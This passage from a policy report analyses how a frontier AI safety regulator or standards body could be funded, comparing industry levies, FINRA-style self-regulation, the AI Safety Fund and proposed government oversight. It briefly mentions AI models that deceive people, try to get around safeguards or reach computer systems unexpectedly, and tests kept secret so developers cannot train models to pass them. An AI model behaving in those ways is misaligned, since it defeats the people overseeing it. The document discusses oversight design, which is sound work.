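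Nearly all the firms expected to fund FASB, FINRA and INPO do so, and a firm that refused would risk losing something it can't easily do without. The law creates that risk directly for firms that fund FASB and FINRA, and an insurer creates a similar risk for those that fund INPO. The ASA collects widely from advertisers who use agencies because the charge is tiny and automatic, but it collects less where the charge isn't automatic. IPSO has neither a similar threat nor an automatic charge, and it is the only one of the five that a firm can escape by not paying.

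Public regulators also oversee or back most of these bodies. The SEC oversees FASB and FINRA, the NRC can close a nuclear plant, and Ofcom backs the ASA on broadcast advertising. IPSO has no comparable regulator behind it, partly because many people in Britain, including some critics of the press, are wary of giving the government power over newspapers.

These patterns come from a biased sample, because they are drawn from bodies that have survived. The same table in 2005 would have included the PCC as a success, with its blind levy and nearly all the national newspapers paying. Its predecessor, the Press Council, had already lost the public's confidence and closed. Failed schemes in other industries may have left fewer records, and some may also have had a public regulator in the background or an automatic charge. If most of the failures shared these features too, they would do little to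 explain why the survivors lasted.

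## What frontier AI developers pay for and propose

Some frontier AI developers have pooled money for safety research, though they don't yet have a regulator of their own. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association they had founded. Four philanthropic donors also contributed: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's web page *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at over $10m, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts it at $12m.

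The fund was a joint donation, not a levy. Neither document gives a formula for what each company should pay or shows how much of the money came from the philanthropists. The Forum writes about spending the fund's "remaining" money but not about collecting more.

### What the money bought

In its first round, the fund gave $4m to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000, for work on biological risks, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI models. In its second round, in November 2025, it gave just over $5.2m to 11 recipients, an average of about $470,000, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

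One grant helped the research group SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory. A model that answers them well might help somebody do dangerous work. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so a developer that gave nothing to the fund presumably benefits as much as one that contributed.

Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help with a bacterial attack. The Forum planned to release them only after a review of whether the prompts themselves were dangerous. A fund could reward its contributors by sharing sensitive material like this only with them, but developers who hadn't paid would then test their models less thoroughly, which would work against the fund's purpose of improving safety.

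The sums are small compared with the cost of a regulator. The Forum's own operating revenue was $3m in its 2025 financial year. If the six companies on its board had shared that equally, each would have paid $500,000, though the annual report does not include a schedule of dues. *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*, a critical essay by Tech Trenches, puts the 2024 operating revenue of FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, at $1.62bn, which is 540 times the Forum's.

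### When the fund's manager closed

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The second round of grants therefore came directly from the companies' association.

The Forum's six board members work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By comparison, bookmakers have only six of the 14 seats on the greyhound fund's board. The Forum doesn't list Amazon or Meta among the AI Safety Fund's supporters, so two of the six companies may be overseeing money they didn't contribute to. Neither was a founding member, so they may have joined too late to contribute.

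The change of manager matters more for the research agenda than for the existing budget, which was probably safe either way because a company can't easily take back a donation. The topics of the two rounds mostly concern what AI models can do rather than how the companies behave, such as whether they delay a release after a bad test result. A researcher who wanted to compare the six companies on that point would have to ask the Forum, an association of those companies, for the money. The Forum might well agree, but a researcher who expected a refusal would probably not apply.

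The Virology Capabilities Test is some evidence against this worry, since it can show that a member's product is dangerous. But neither the web page nor the annual report explains who picks the grantees, whether board members stay out of decisions that affect their employers, or whether a grantee needs permission to publish. In Britain, by contrast, responsibility for funding gambling research has moved from a charity that depended on operators' donations to a public research funder.

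### The body that Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models before their release, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be much larger than a research fund and would need money mainly for expert staff and the computing power to run large-scale tests.

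Any model that scored above a threshold on a set of benchmarks would count as a frontier model, and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The developer would give the model to the standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test it for skills in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

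Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover foreign models and openly released ones, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Hassabis is clearer about compulsory testing than about compulsory payment. He expects most of the money to come from industry but proposes no formula, so his plan isn't yet a levy, voluntary or statutory. A law could require every frontier developer to have its models tested but leave payment voluntary. A developer could then have its models tested at its rivals' expense, unless the body charged for each test or refused to test non-payers' models.

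He does offer developers prestige as a reason to take part. He told Axios that being a designated frontier developer would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In theory, a title like this can persuade a firm to pay even if others don't. But any developer whose model meets the benchmarks would earn the title, even without contributing, so it gives firms no reason to pay.

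TechCentral reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the proposal within a day. It suggests that the industry wanted to prevent another shutdown as chaotic as that of Fable 5, a leading AI model that the US government had shut down overnight about a month earlier. If so, the companies were responding to a threat from government, as the bookmakers had. None of the three promised to pay a particular share.

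### What the companies have confirmed

Hassabis wanted the body to be running by the end of 2026. In September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing such a body. CNN's sources described the same talks (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI then confirmed that the three companies were working on the idea, but most of the details still come from unnamed sources.

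| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a body modelled on FINRA | OpenAI's statement of 15 September |
| They were discussing it before 12 September | Unnamed people who spoke to The Information |
| It may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed people who spoke to The Information |
| They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight | The Information's report of 24 September |
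| It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors | Press reports that followed The Information's |

The companies originally wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed. According to The Information, as relayed by Stan, they gave it up because a draft White House executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. If that account is right, the companies are going ahead with the part of the FINRA model they control, without the public regulator that supervises FINRA. The resulting body would look more like IPSO, the British press regulator, which a publisher can leave whenever it likes.

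Stan adds that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers. These affect funding as well as safety, because a company is more likely to keep paying a body that can't punish it, but also less likely to fear the consequences of leaving.

Hassabis has less control over the outcome than he did in July. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He plans to spend more time on policy, but other people now run the business whose money the body would need.

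### The White House accord

While the companies were planning their own body, the White House reached a separate agreement with six of them on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

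The six companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company is supposed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
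| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

None of these commitments involves common funding. Each company will hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there, and the timetable includes no central pool of funds, random assignment or repeat inspections. A committee of each company's own board will review compliance, whereas Gujarat's auditors at least reported to a regulator that could punish the factory.

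The Standards Authority might eventually help by certifying auditors and rejecting careless ones. But the companies are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of December, and the Authority may not exist until early 2027. By then each company will already be working with an auditor it chose and will have a reason to want that auditor certified.

The companies have also made broader promises. On 4 December, executives from several of them attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National describes the principles as industry-backed guidelines that aren't meant to shape a future system of regulation.

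### Who might not pay

The companies' records on the four main schemes show which companies are most likely to pay for a regulator. SpaceX is in the table because it owns xAI.

| Company | Listed supporter of the AI Safety Fund | Seat on the Forum's board | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
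| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Amazon | – | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | – | – | – | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | Yes |

Three companies take part in everything, while the others are more selective. Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia have all signed the accord. Under the accord, no company is asked to pay for anyone else's safety work, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would pay into a common fund. A levy on frontier models might not cover Nvidia anyway, since it mainly sells chips to the other companies.

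xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral. This doesn't prove that it is unwilling to pay. The Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute, so xAI may not have applied or may not have qualified. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Hassabis's plan "a good starting point for discussions", which is friendlier than a refusal but doesn't commit him to anything.

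Gold reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body. Meta has a seat at the Forum, so it doesn't object to every joint body. But a company can willingly join an association that publishes good practice and still oppose one that could delay its products.

Chinese developers have even less reason to pay. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. The United States could keep an untested Chinese model off its market, but that wouldn't matter much to a developer that earns little there. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, also rejects the idea behind the scheme, arguing that security comes from broad access to AI, not from technological barriers.

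A developer can't withdraw an openly released model once people have downloaded it, so a US ban would have to be enforced against the American companies that run copies. A developer that gives its model away may earn little from it directly, and so would owe little under a levy based on revenue. Yet the model would cost as much to test as a commercial one of the same ability, and might need more testing because nobody could correct a mistake later.

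The Authority might still be able to operate if none of these companies paid. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may each gain enough from better testing, or from avoiding a disorderly government shutdown, to pay without the rest. In a post of September 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a "duopoly" at the frontier. If he is right, Olson's argument about large beneficiaries suggests that the two companies would have good reason to pay alone. The Authority would then depend on income from the companies it most needed to inspect.

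### A cartel or a lenient inspector?

Some critics of the plan think the body would be lenient with the companies that fund it, while others think those companies would use it to hold back their competitors.

Tech Trenches makes the first criticism, identifying three ways in which developers could influence the body that Hassabis describes: they would pay for it, help to write the early tests, and gain some influence over the threshold for a frontier model. Hassabis gives no date by which the body must have its own secret tests. Tech Trenches concedes that independent experts would sit on the board, but argues that the results would favour the industry even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

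The essay's main evidence comes from brokers. The law professor Andrew Tuch read every disciplinary case that FINRA brought between 2008 and 2013 and found that it punished 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. The low number suggests leniency, but we can't tell from it how many bankers broke the rules or how many cases a public regulator handled instead.

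The essay is more persuasive about the value of time. Suppose three companies each pay $100m a year towards the standards body, and a month's delay to a new model would cost one of them $1bn. Avoiding that delay once would save the company as much as it contributes in ten years. It therefore has far more reason to care about who runs the tests than about the size of the levy.

The second criticism comes from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes his view that the dispute over rules is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these developers, and both he and they have an interest in how those questions are settled.

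His charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Companies that share the cost of a virus-related test aren't restricting anybody's output. But Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development, which is closer to what a cartel does. Safety might justify a slowdown, but the companies that would benefit from any rise in prices shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether it does.

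Sacks made a similar accusation in the same post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop asking for an exemption from competition law. He also claimed that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, isn't independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, but he gave no details of these ties. Pooling money wouldn't remove such ties, because they don't depend on who pays the evaluator.

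A month earlier, Sacks had objected to almost the opposite feature of the plan, its ties to government. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports him, quotes him as calling the "self" in self-regulation a "total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government. He compared it to a DMV, the type of state office that issues driving licences, and predicted long delays followed by regulatory capture. If the Authority really has no government oversight, his objection to government ties no longer applies, but the risk of capture is greater because no public regulator would be watching for it.

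Freedom Bunker adds that an expensive system of regulation could keep new companies out. Whether it would depends on which costs are fixed. Suppose one developer has revenue of $20bn and another has $200m. A levy of 0.1% would cost the first $20m and the second $200,000. But if preparing a model for the tests costs every developer $5m, that is 0.025% of the large developer's revenue and 2.5% of the small one's. A proportional levy therefore spreads the cost of the regulator fairly evenly, but not the cost of complying with its rules. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect many small firms, but not one that built a very capable model.

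The two criticisms could both be true, because tests that large developers helped to write might be easy for them to pass and expensive for anyone else. Both problems would be less serious if the companies had no say over the tests or the threshold, whoever paid.

### Liability instead of a regulator

Sacks told CBS News that safety was the developers' responsibility (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explains that he prefers product liability, under which courts can make a company compensate people its product harms, to a system of official approval. She notes that Europe has already moved towards product liability, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026.

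Liability works even on companies that refuse to join anything, but it is weaker against very large disasters. If a company worth $500bn caused $2 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a quarter of it, so the prospect of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Liability also doesn't fund shared research.

Judging by the American nuclear industry, liability and joint inspection can work together. But AI companies don't have to share the cost of one another's accidents as nuclear operators do, so they have a weaker financial reason to pay for checks on their rivals.

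Another law-based objection is to political control of the regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. This argument supports keeping some distance between government and the standards body, but it doesn't require the companies to take the government's place.

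### Amodei's case for a law

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants government to have the final say even though his company is helping to plan the Authority. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026), he complained that Congress can take years to act while AI changes much faster. According to TechCentral, he called for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

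Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five elements that a law should include: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises his view as a warning that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves.

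Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If each developer hired and paid a licensed tester, the tester would still have a reason to please its client, as auditors did in Gujarat even though the law required the audits. Licensing would help only if the government were willing to revoke the licences of dishonest testers.

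InfoCom also reports Amodei's argument that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. Free-riding on a levy is less damaging, because a fund supported by four of five equal firms still has 80% of its money and can do most of its work. But if one of five developers releases a dangerous model, the other four developers' tests may not prevent any harm. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. It makes the case for compulsory safety rules much stronger than the case for a compulsory levy to fund them.

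Anthropic's conduct shows how far a company may go voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help develop its successors, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days. A company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals three months to catch up, but it would lose much less ground if they waited too. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, a larger sacrifice than most levies would require.

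Amodei thinks competition can encourage such behaviour. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that other companies then take more interest in those practices. His evidence, though, is his own experience of recruitment. A levy could work the same way if engineers preferred employers that paid it, but the advantage would fade once every company paid.

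Critics such as Sacks see Amodei's proposals as an attempt to write rules that suit Anthropic. A law that exempted small developers and gave a public body control of the tests would partly address that criticism. It wouldn't address Sacks's prediction of long delays, which would affect Anthropic's models too.

A law became more likely during the autumn. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton, though the White House may not welcome their bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Representative Lori Trahan has released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI rules, and that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. In theory, this should make a voluntary body more attractive to developers if they expect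 it to prevent some of these rules. California can act without the president's signature, so it may be the more credible threat while he opposes regulation.

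## Design options for a frontier AI safety levy

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI haven't published a formula for funding it. A levy would need one, along with rules about who has to join, what happens when a firm refuses, and who controls the money after firms pay.

### What to charge, and how much

Revenue is the simplest base for a levy because companies already measure it. In May 2026 Anthropic put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $47bn. A 0.1% levy on that would raise about $47m a year, over four times the $10m the AI Safety Fund started with.

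Anthropic has grown since then. It earned $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and at that pace it would owe about $68m a year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) implies that OpenAI would owe $40m, though its figure comes from an unnamed person rather than a regulatory filing like Anthropic's. The two companies would pay about $108m between them, and the fund would lose 63% of that if Anthropic left.

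A levy based on spending could make OpenAI the larger payer, because it spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of press reports, gives an adjusted operating margin (profit as a share of revenue, with some costs left out) of −109% for OpenAI and 15% for Anthropic. These margins imply that, leaving out the same costs, OpenAI spent about $20.9bn in the quarter and Anthropic about $14.4bn.

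| Base | Anthropic's share | OpenAI's share | Income lost if the larger payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| Operating costs | 41% | 59% | 59% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding Google as a third payer would make the levy less dependent on Anthropic. Google sells AI as part of search, phones and cloud services, so someone would have to decide how much of its revenue to count. If they counted $25bn, Google would pay $25m and Anthropic's share of the levy would fall to 51%.

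The choice of year matters even more than the choice of base. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59bn, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. A 0.1% levy on the previous year's revenue would have charged it $4.6m in 2026, while the same rate on its revenue for just the first nine months of 2026 comes to $33m. Charging on revenue from the latest four quarters would keep up better with a growing industry.

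Firms can shrink most bases without refusing to pay, as bookmakers did when their customers moved online.

| Base | How a firm could reduce its bill | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Sell through partners, or bundle AI with other products | Charge on what the final customer pays |
| Training compute | Train more efficiently, or do more of the work after the main training run | Count every stage of training |
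| Research spending | Label research as product development | Use the figure in the firm's tax return |
| Capital spending | Rent data centres instead of building them | Count rent and leases |
| Equal shares | Leave | A deposit or a law |

Developers already count sales through partners differently. According to the same Russian summary, Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Suppose customers spend $1bn on a model through a cloud company, which keeps half. A developer that counts the full amount would owe $1m, while one that counts only its own half would owe $500,000 for the same sales.

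A levy on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, would cover developers that give their models away, which is the best argument for it. But a developer that learned to train an equally capable model with half the compute would pay half as much, even though the model would be no safer. Equal shares would avoid arguments about what to measure, but three companies sharing $108m would pay $36m each, and a new developer with revenue of $200m couldn't afford that. Revenue seems the best of these options, perhaps with a minimum payment for anyone who trains a very large model.

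A levy of 0.1% of revenue would pay for a serious testing body but not a large regulator. It would raise $108m a year from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that a good AI engineer costs about $1m a year, so sixty engineers would use more than half of the money, before any spending on computing time. To match the $1.3bn budget that Thomas gives for FINRA, the two companies would have to pay about 1.2% of revenue.

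### Getting firms to join and keep paying

A participation threshold, which delays the levy until enough companies join, could reassure each company that it won't pay alone. The threshold shouldn't require every company to join, because companies that join one AI agreement often stay out of the next. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

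The threshold for starting the levy should also be based on the number of companies that agree to pay, not their revenue. If the payers needed at least half of the three companies' combined revenue, Anthropic could block the levy alone, since the other two have 49% between them. If any two of the three were enough, no company could block it alone. The third might then free-ride, but the fund could start work while somebody tried to persuade it to join.

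The advertising industry's blind collection wouldn't work here, because a regulator with only three payers can tell who has stopped paying. The fund might as well publish each firm's payment and name those that refuse. But a payment of $40m under a 0.1% levy reveals revenue of $40bn, which a private company may not want its competitors to know. Publishing the figures once a year, some months late, would make them less useful to competitors.

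Deposits deal more directly with the threat of companies leaving. If each company deposited two years' payments on joining and forfeited them on leaving, the regulator could offend a company without immediately having to dismiss staff. Companies might object to tying up the money, but OpenAI's deposit would be $80m, less than it loses in a day at its third-quarter rate.

A company could also give the regulator shares. Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The fund isn't specifically for safety, and Anthropic hasn't yet explained how it will govern it, but the idea would suit a regulator. At a valuation of $1tn, 0.1% of a company's shares are worth $1bn, and spending 4% of that a year would provide $40m. But the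 regulator would have to sell the shares quickly, or every damaging finding about the company would reduce the regulator's own wealth.

The fund could also reserve some benefits for payers. These should be commercial, because withholding safety information from other firms would make their models more dangerous. For example, payers could have their models tested at no extra charge, while other firms paid the full cost of, say, $5m a model. Payers and non-payers should wait in the same queue, or the fund would in effect be selling faster approval.

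### Reasons to pay from outside the levy

Government contracts could give firms another reason to pay. Thomas suggests that US agencies could, without a new law, buy only from developers that follow the self-regulator's approved standards. A developer that expected to make $100m a year in profit from federal contracts would rather pay a $40m levy than lose them. Agencies would have to require payment of the levy as well as compliance with the safety standards, because a firm could otherwise meet the standards and leave others to pay. This requirement would have little effect on developers that sell nothing to the government.

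Insurance keeps American nuclear operators paying for inspections, but AI companies can't yet rely on it in the same way. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves* that private insurers together offer only $500m of cover for a nuclear plant, less than for a single commercial aircraft. Cyber-insurance, which is closer to AI, failed for decades to make customers safer. It has recently done better, but mostly by getting them to take basic precautions such as installing updates promptly. An insurer can check whether a company installs updates much more easily than it can price the risk of a model helping someone make a virus.

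State laws might create a demand for audits. California's SB 813, as Thomas described it in April 2026 when the bill was still pending, would set up a public commission to license "independent verification organizations". Participation would be voluntary, but a developer verified by one of these organizations would receive some protection from liability. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay a verifier, but not to pay into a common fund unless the state accepted only audits that the fund had commissioned. For other state measures on AI audits, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, it also matters whether a developer must have an audit and whether it can choose and pay the auditor itself.

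A legal duty to hire an auditor could make a levy harder to establish. A company that already pays $10m for its own audit may see a levy as paying twice, and will prefer the auditor it chose. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the company count its levy payment as the audit fee.

### Protecting the regulator from its payers

A separate levy fund is useful only if the companies that pay into it don't run it. IPSO's fund, however, is run by the publishers that pay the levy. An AI fund would do better with a board of outsiders and a budget the board couldn't reopen for several years. Testing costs could rise quickly in that time, so the budget could include a set amount for each additional model.

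Random assignment of assessors would suit AI less well than it suited Gujarat, because AI has so few assessors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the developer eventually choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government assign another. A marked difference between their assessments would lead to a review. This would reduce the influence of the developer's choice without requiring a large pool of assessors. However, it would make every examination more expensive, and two assessors who shared the same mistaken assumption would still agree.

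Independent governors should outnumber industry governors. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority for AI. But under his rules, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. He wants the industry to respect the independent governors, but this rule lets developers veto the people who are supposed to be able to outvote them. A public body or a panel of outsiders could make the appointments instead, though the industry might find it easier to dismiss those appointees as ignorant.

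The Standards Authority already faces this problem. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that its working group has been discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Some of the candidates may be very independent, but they would still owe their jobs to a process that the payers set up.

Payers should have no power to stop publication, but some findings would be dangerous to publish in full. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer, and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. The public rating matters most for independence, because without it a developer could argue that any embarrassing finding was too dangerous to publish.

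Limits on moving between the regulator and the companies are harder to get right. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, and one who used to work there may still own its shares. A long ban on joining the companies would address the first problem but might leave the regulator unable to hire good assessors. A reasonable compromise would be to make assessors wait a year before joining a company they have assessed, and to bar them from assessing any company whose shares they own. Good pay would make the wait easier to accept.

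### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, combine several of these ideas. Their fund would work as follows:

1. AI companies contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. The Frontier Model Forum brings the first contributors together, and philanthropists can add money.
2. An independent non-profit organisation runs the fund, taking advice from industry and civil society.
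3. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use.
4. The fund chooses and pays the assessor for each company.
5. The company gives the assessor secure access to its model.
6. The fund replaces the assessor after a set period. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

At this rate, a company spending $19bn would pay about $10m and one spending $100bn would pay $50m. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts to the audit fees of large American companies. Step 4 matters most because it prevents a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work.

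However, capital spending is an awkward base for the levy. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has about $895bn in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If much of this is rent for data centres that other companies build, the levy would charge those companies and largely miss Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie could fix this by also counting rented computing.

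They cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for step 2. But Meridian had announced its closure the month before they wrote, so a fund like this also needs a rule about who replaces its manager.

Their proposal also gives the fund no way to make a company pay. A company that retaliated against an assessor could leave, which makes the sanctions in step 6 hard to enforce. Koivula and Tlaie expect insurance and liability law to strengthen companies' incentives in the long run. Until then, the plan best suits developers that already want outside assessments the public will believe.

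### A self-regulator that answers to government

To keep developers from opting out, Thomas would require any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations to join a self-regulator, which would write rules, examine developers and punish violations. A government agency would approve the self-regulator's rules and budget and could punish it. He would build this agency around part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

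In April 2026 he wanted the Frontier Model Forum to become the self-regulator, with a board seat for every member and fees from the AI companies. By July he wanted developers to elect their representatives, independent governors to hold a majority, and companies that supply computing power to pay a levy. He had evidently become more concerned about the influence of individual developers.

Cloud companies would pay the new levy as a percentage of their customers' spending on computing, within limits set by law, and pass the cost on to those customers, including AI developers. Suppose a cloud company sells $20bn of computing to one AI developer and $80bn to everyone else. A 0.1% levy would raise $100m, of which the developer would bear at most $20m. The developer couldn't stop paying without finding another supplier. The levy would also cover computing used to run openly released Chinese models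 on American servers.

Unless the law exempted them, the customers would include businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and these could reasonably object to paying for its testing. The levy would also make the regulator depend on a few cloud companies, including Google, which is also a developer the regulator would examine. A legal duty to pay would prevent Google from withholding the money, but a voluntary levy would not, so this base would be a poor choice for a voluntary scheme.

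Thomas expects the self-regulator to enforce its rules partly because each developer wants its rivals examined. This may be too optimistic, because in theory members can also gain collectively from weak enforcement. His other safeguard is more convincing. If the self-regulator missed a deadline for writing a rule or wrote an inadequate one, the agency could write its own, which gives developers a reason to act first. But this works only if the agency is willing to act, and Thomas accepts that it would be under political control, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

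### Dividing the regulator's work

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would let developers pay for shared testing tools, but funding for the standards that define "safe" would have to come from outside the industry. They compare companies funding their own evaluators to banks paying for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Their restriction protects the most important decision, since a developer gains much more from an easy standard than from a friendly inspector. A government or foundation could probably afford to fund the standards, because writing them is cheap compared with large-scale testing.

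Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining developers' multi-year payments and promises of model access in one agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. That would help, but companies' money might still reach the evaluators. Unless it passed through an intermediary fund, the evaluators would then have the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate.

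*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, argues against having a single self-regulator. The SEC started with limited powers over financial self-regulators in 1934 and gained much more control in 1975. Frazier expects government control over an AI self-regulator to grow in the same way, because courts won't let a private body exclude firms from a market without close government supervision. He argues that this supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

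Frazier would create several private evaluators instead. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them, and the government would still decide whether to punish a developer or block a model. Frazier leaves open who would pay. If each evaluator had to find its own clients, a developer could look for the most lenient one. A single levy fund could prevent this by paying all the evaluators and deciding which of them examines each model.

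Thomas would probably reply to this kind of criticism that supervision needn't be slow. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect immediately, and major ones often take a few months. That is much faster than Congress, though an AI developer may release another model during those months.

ARI trusts private regulation least. Under its plan, government would set the standards and, at first, do all the examining. Private assessors could later take on some of the work if there were enough good ones, and the regulator would pay them from a fund of developers' fees. ARI would also cap the share of an assessor's revenue that could come from one developer. An assessor with three equally large clients gets a third of its revenue from each, so it couldn't meet a lower cap, and ARI sensibly ties the cap to the size of the market. The plan depends on government hiring enough experts, and Thomas doubts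 it can because Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1m.

### Competition law, small firms and foreign developers

Competitors have a legitimate reason to pool money to test for dangerous capabilities, but they could use their meetings to agree on prices or release dates. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would reduce this risk. The administrator could collect each company's revenue figures without showing them to the others.

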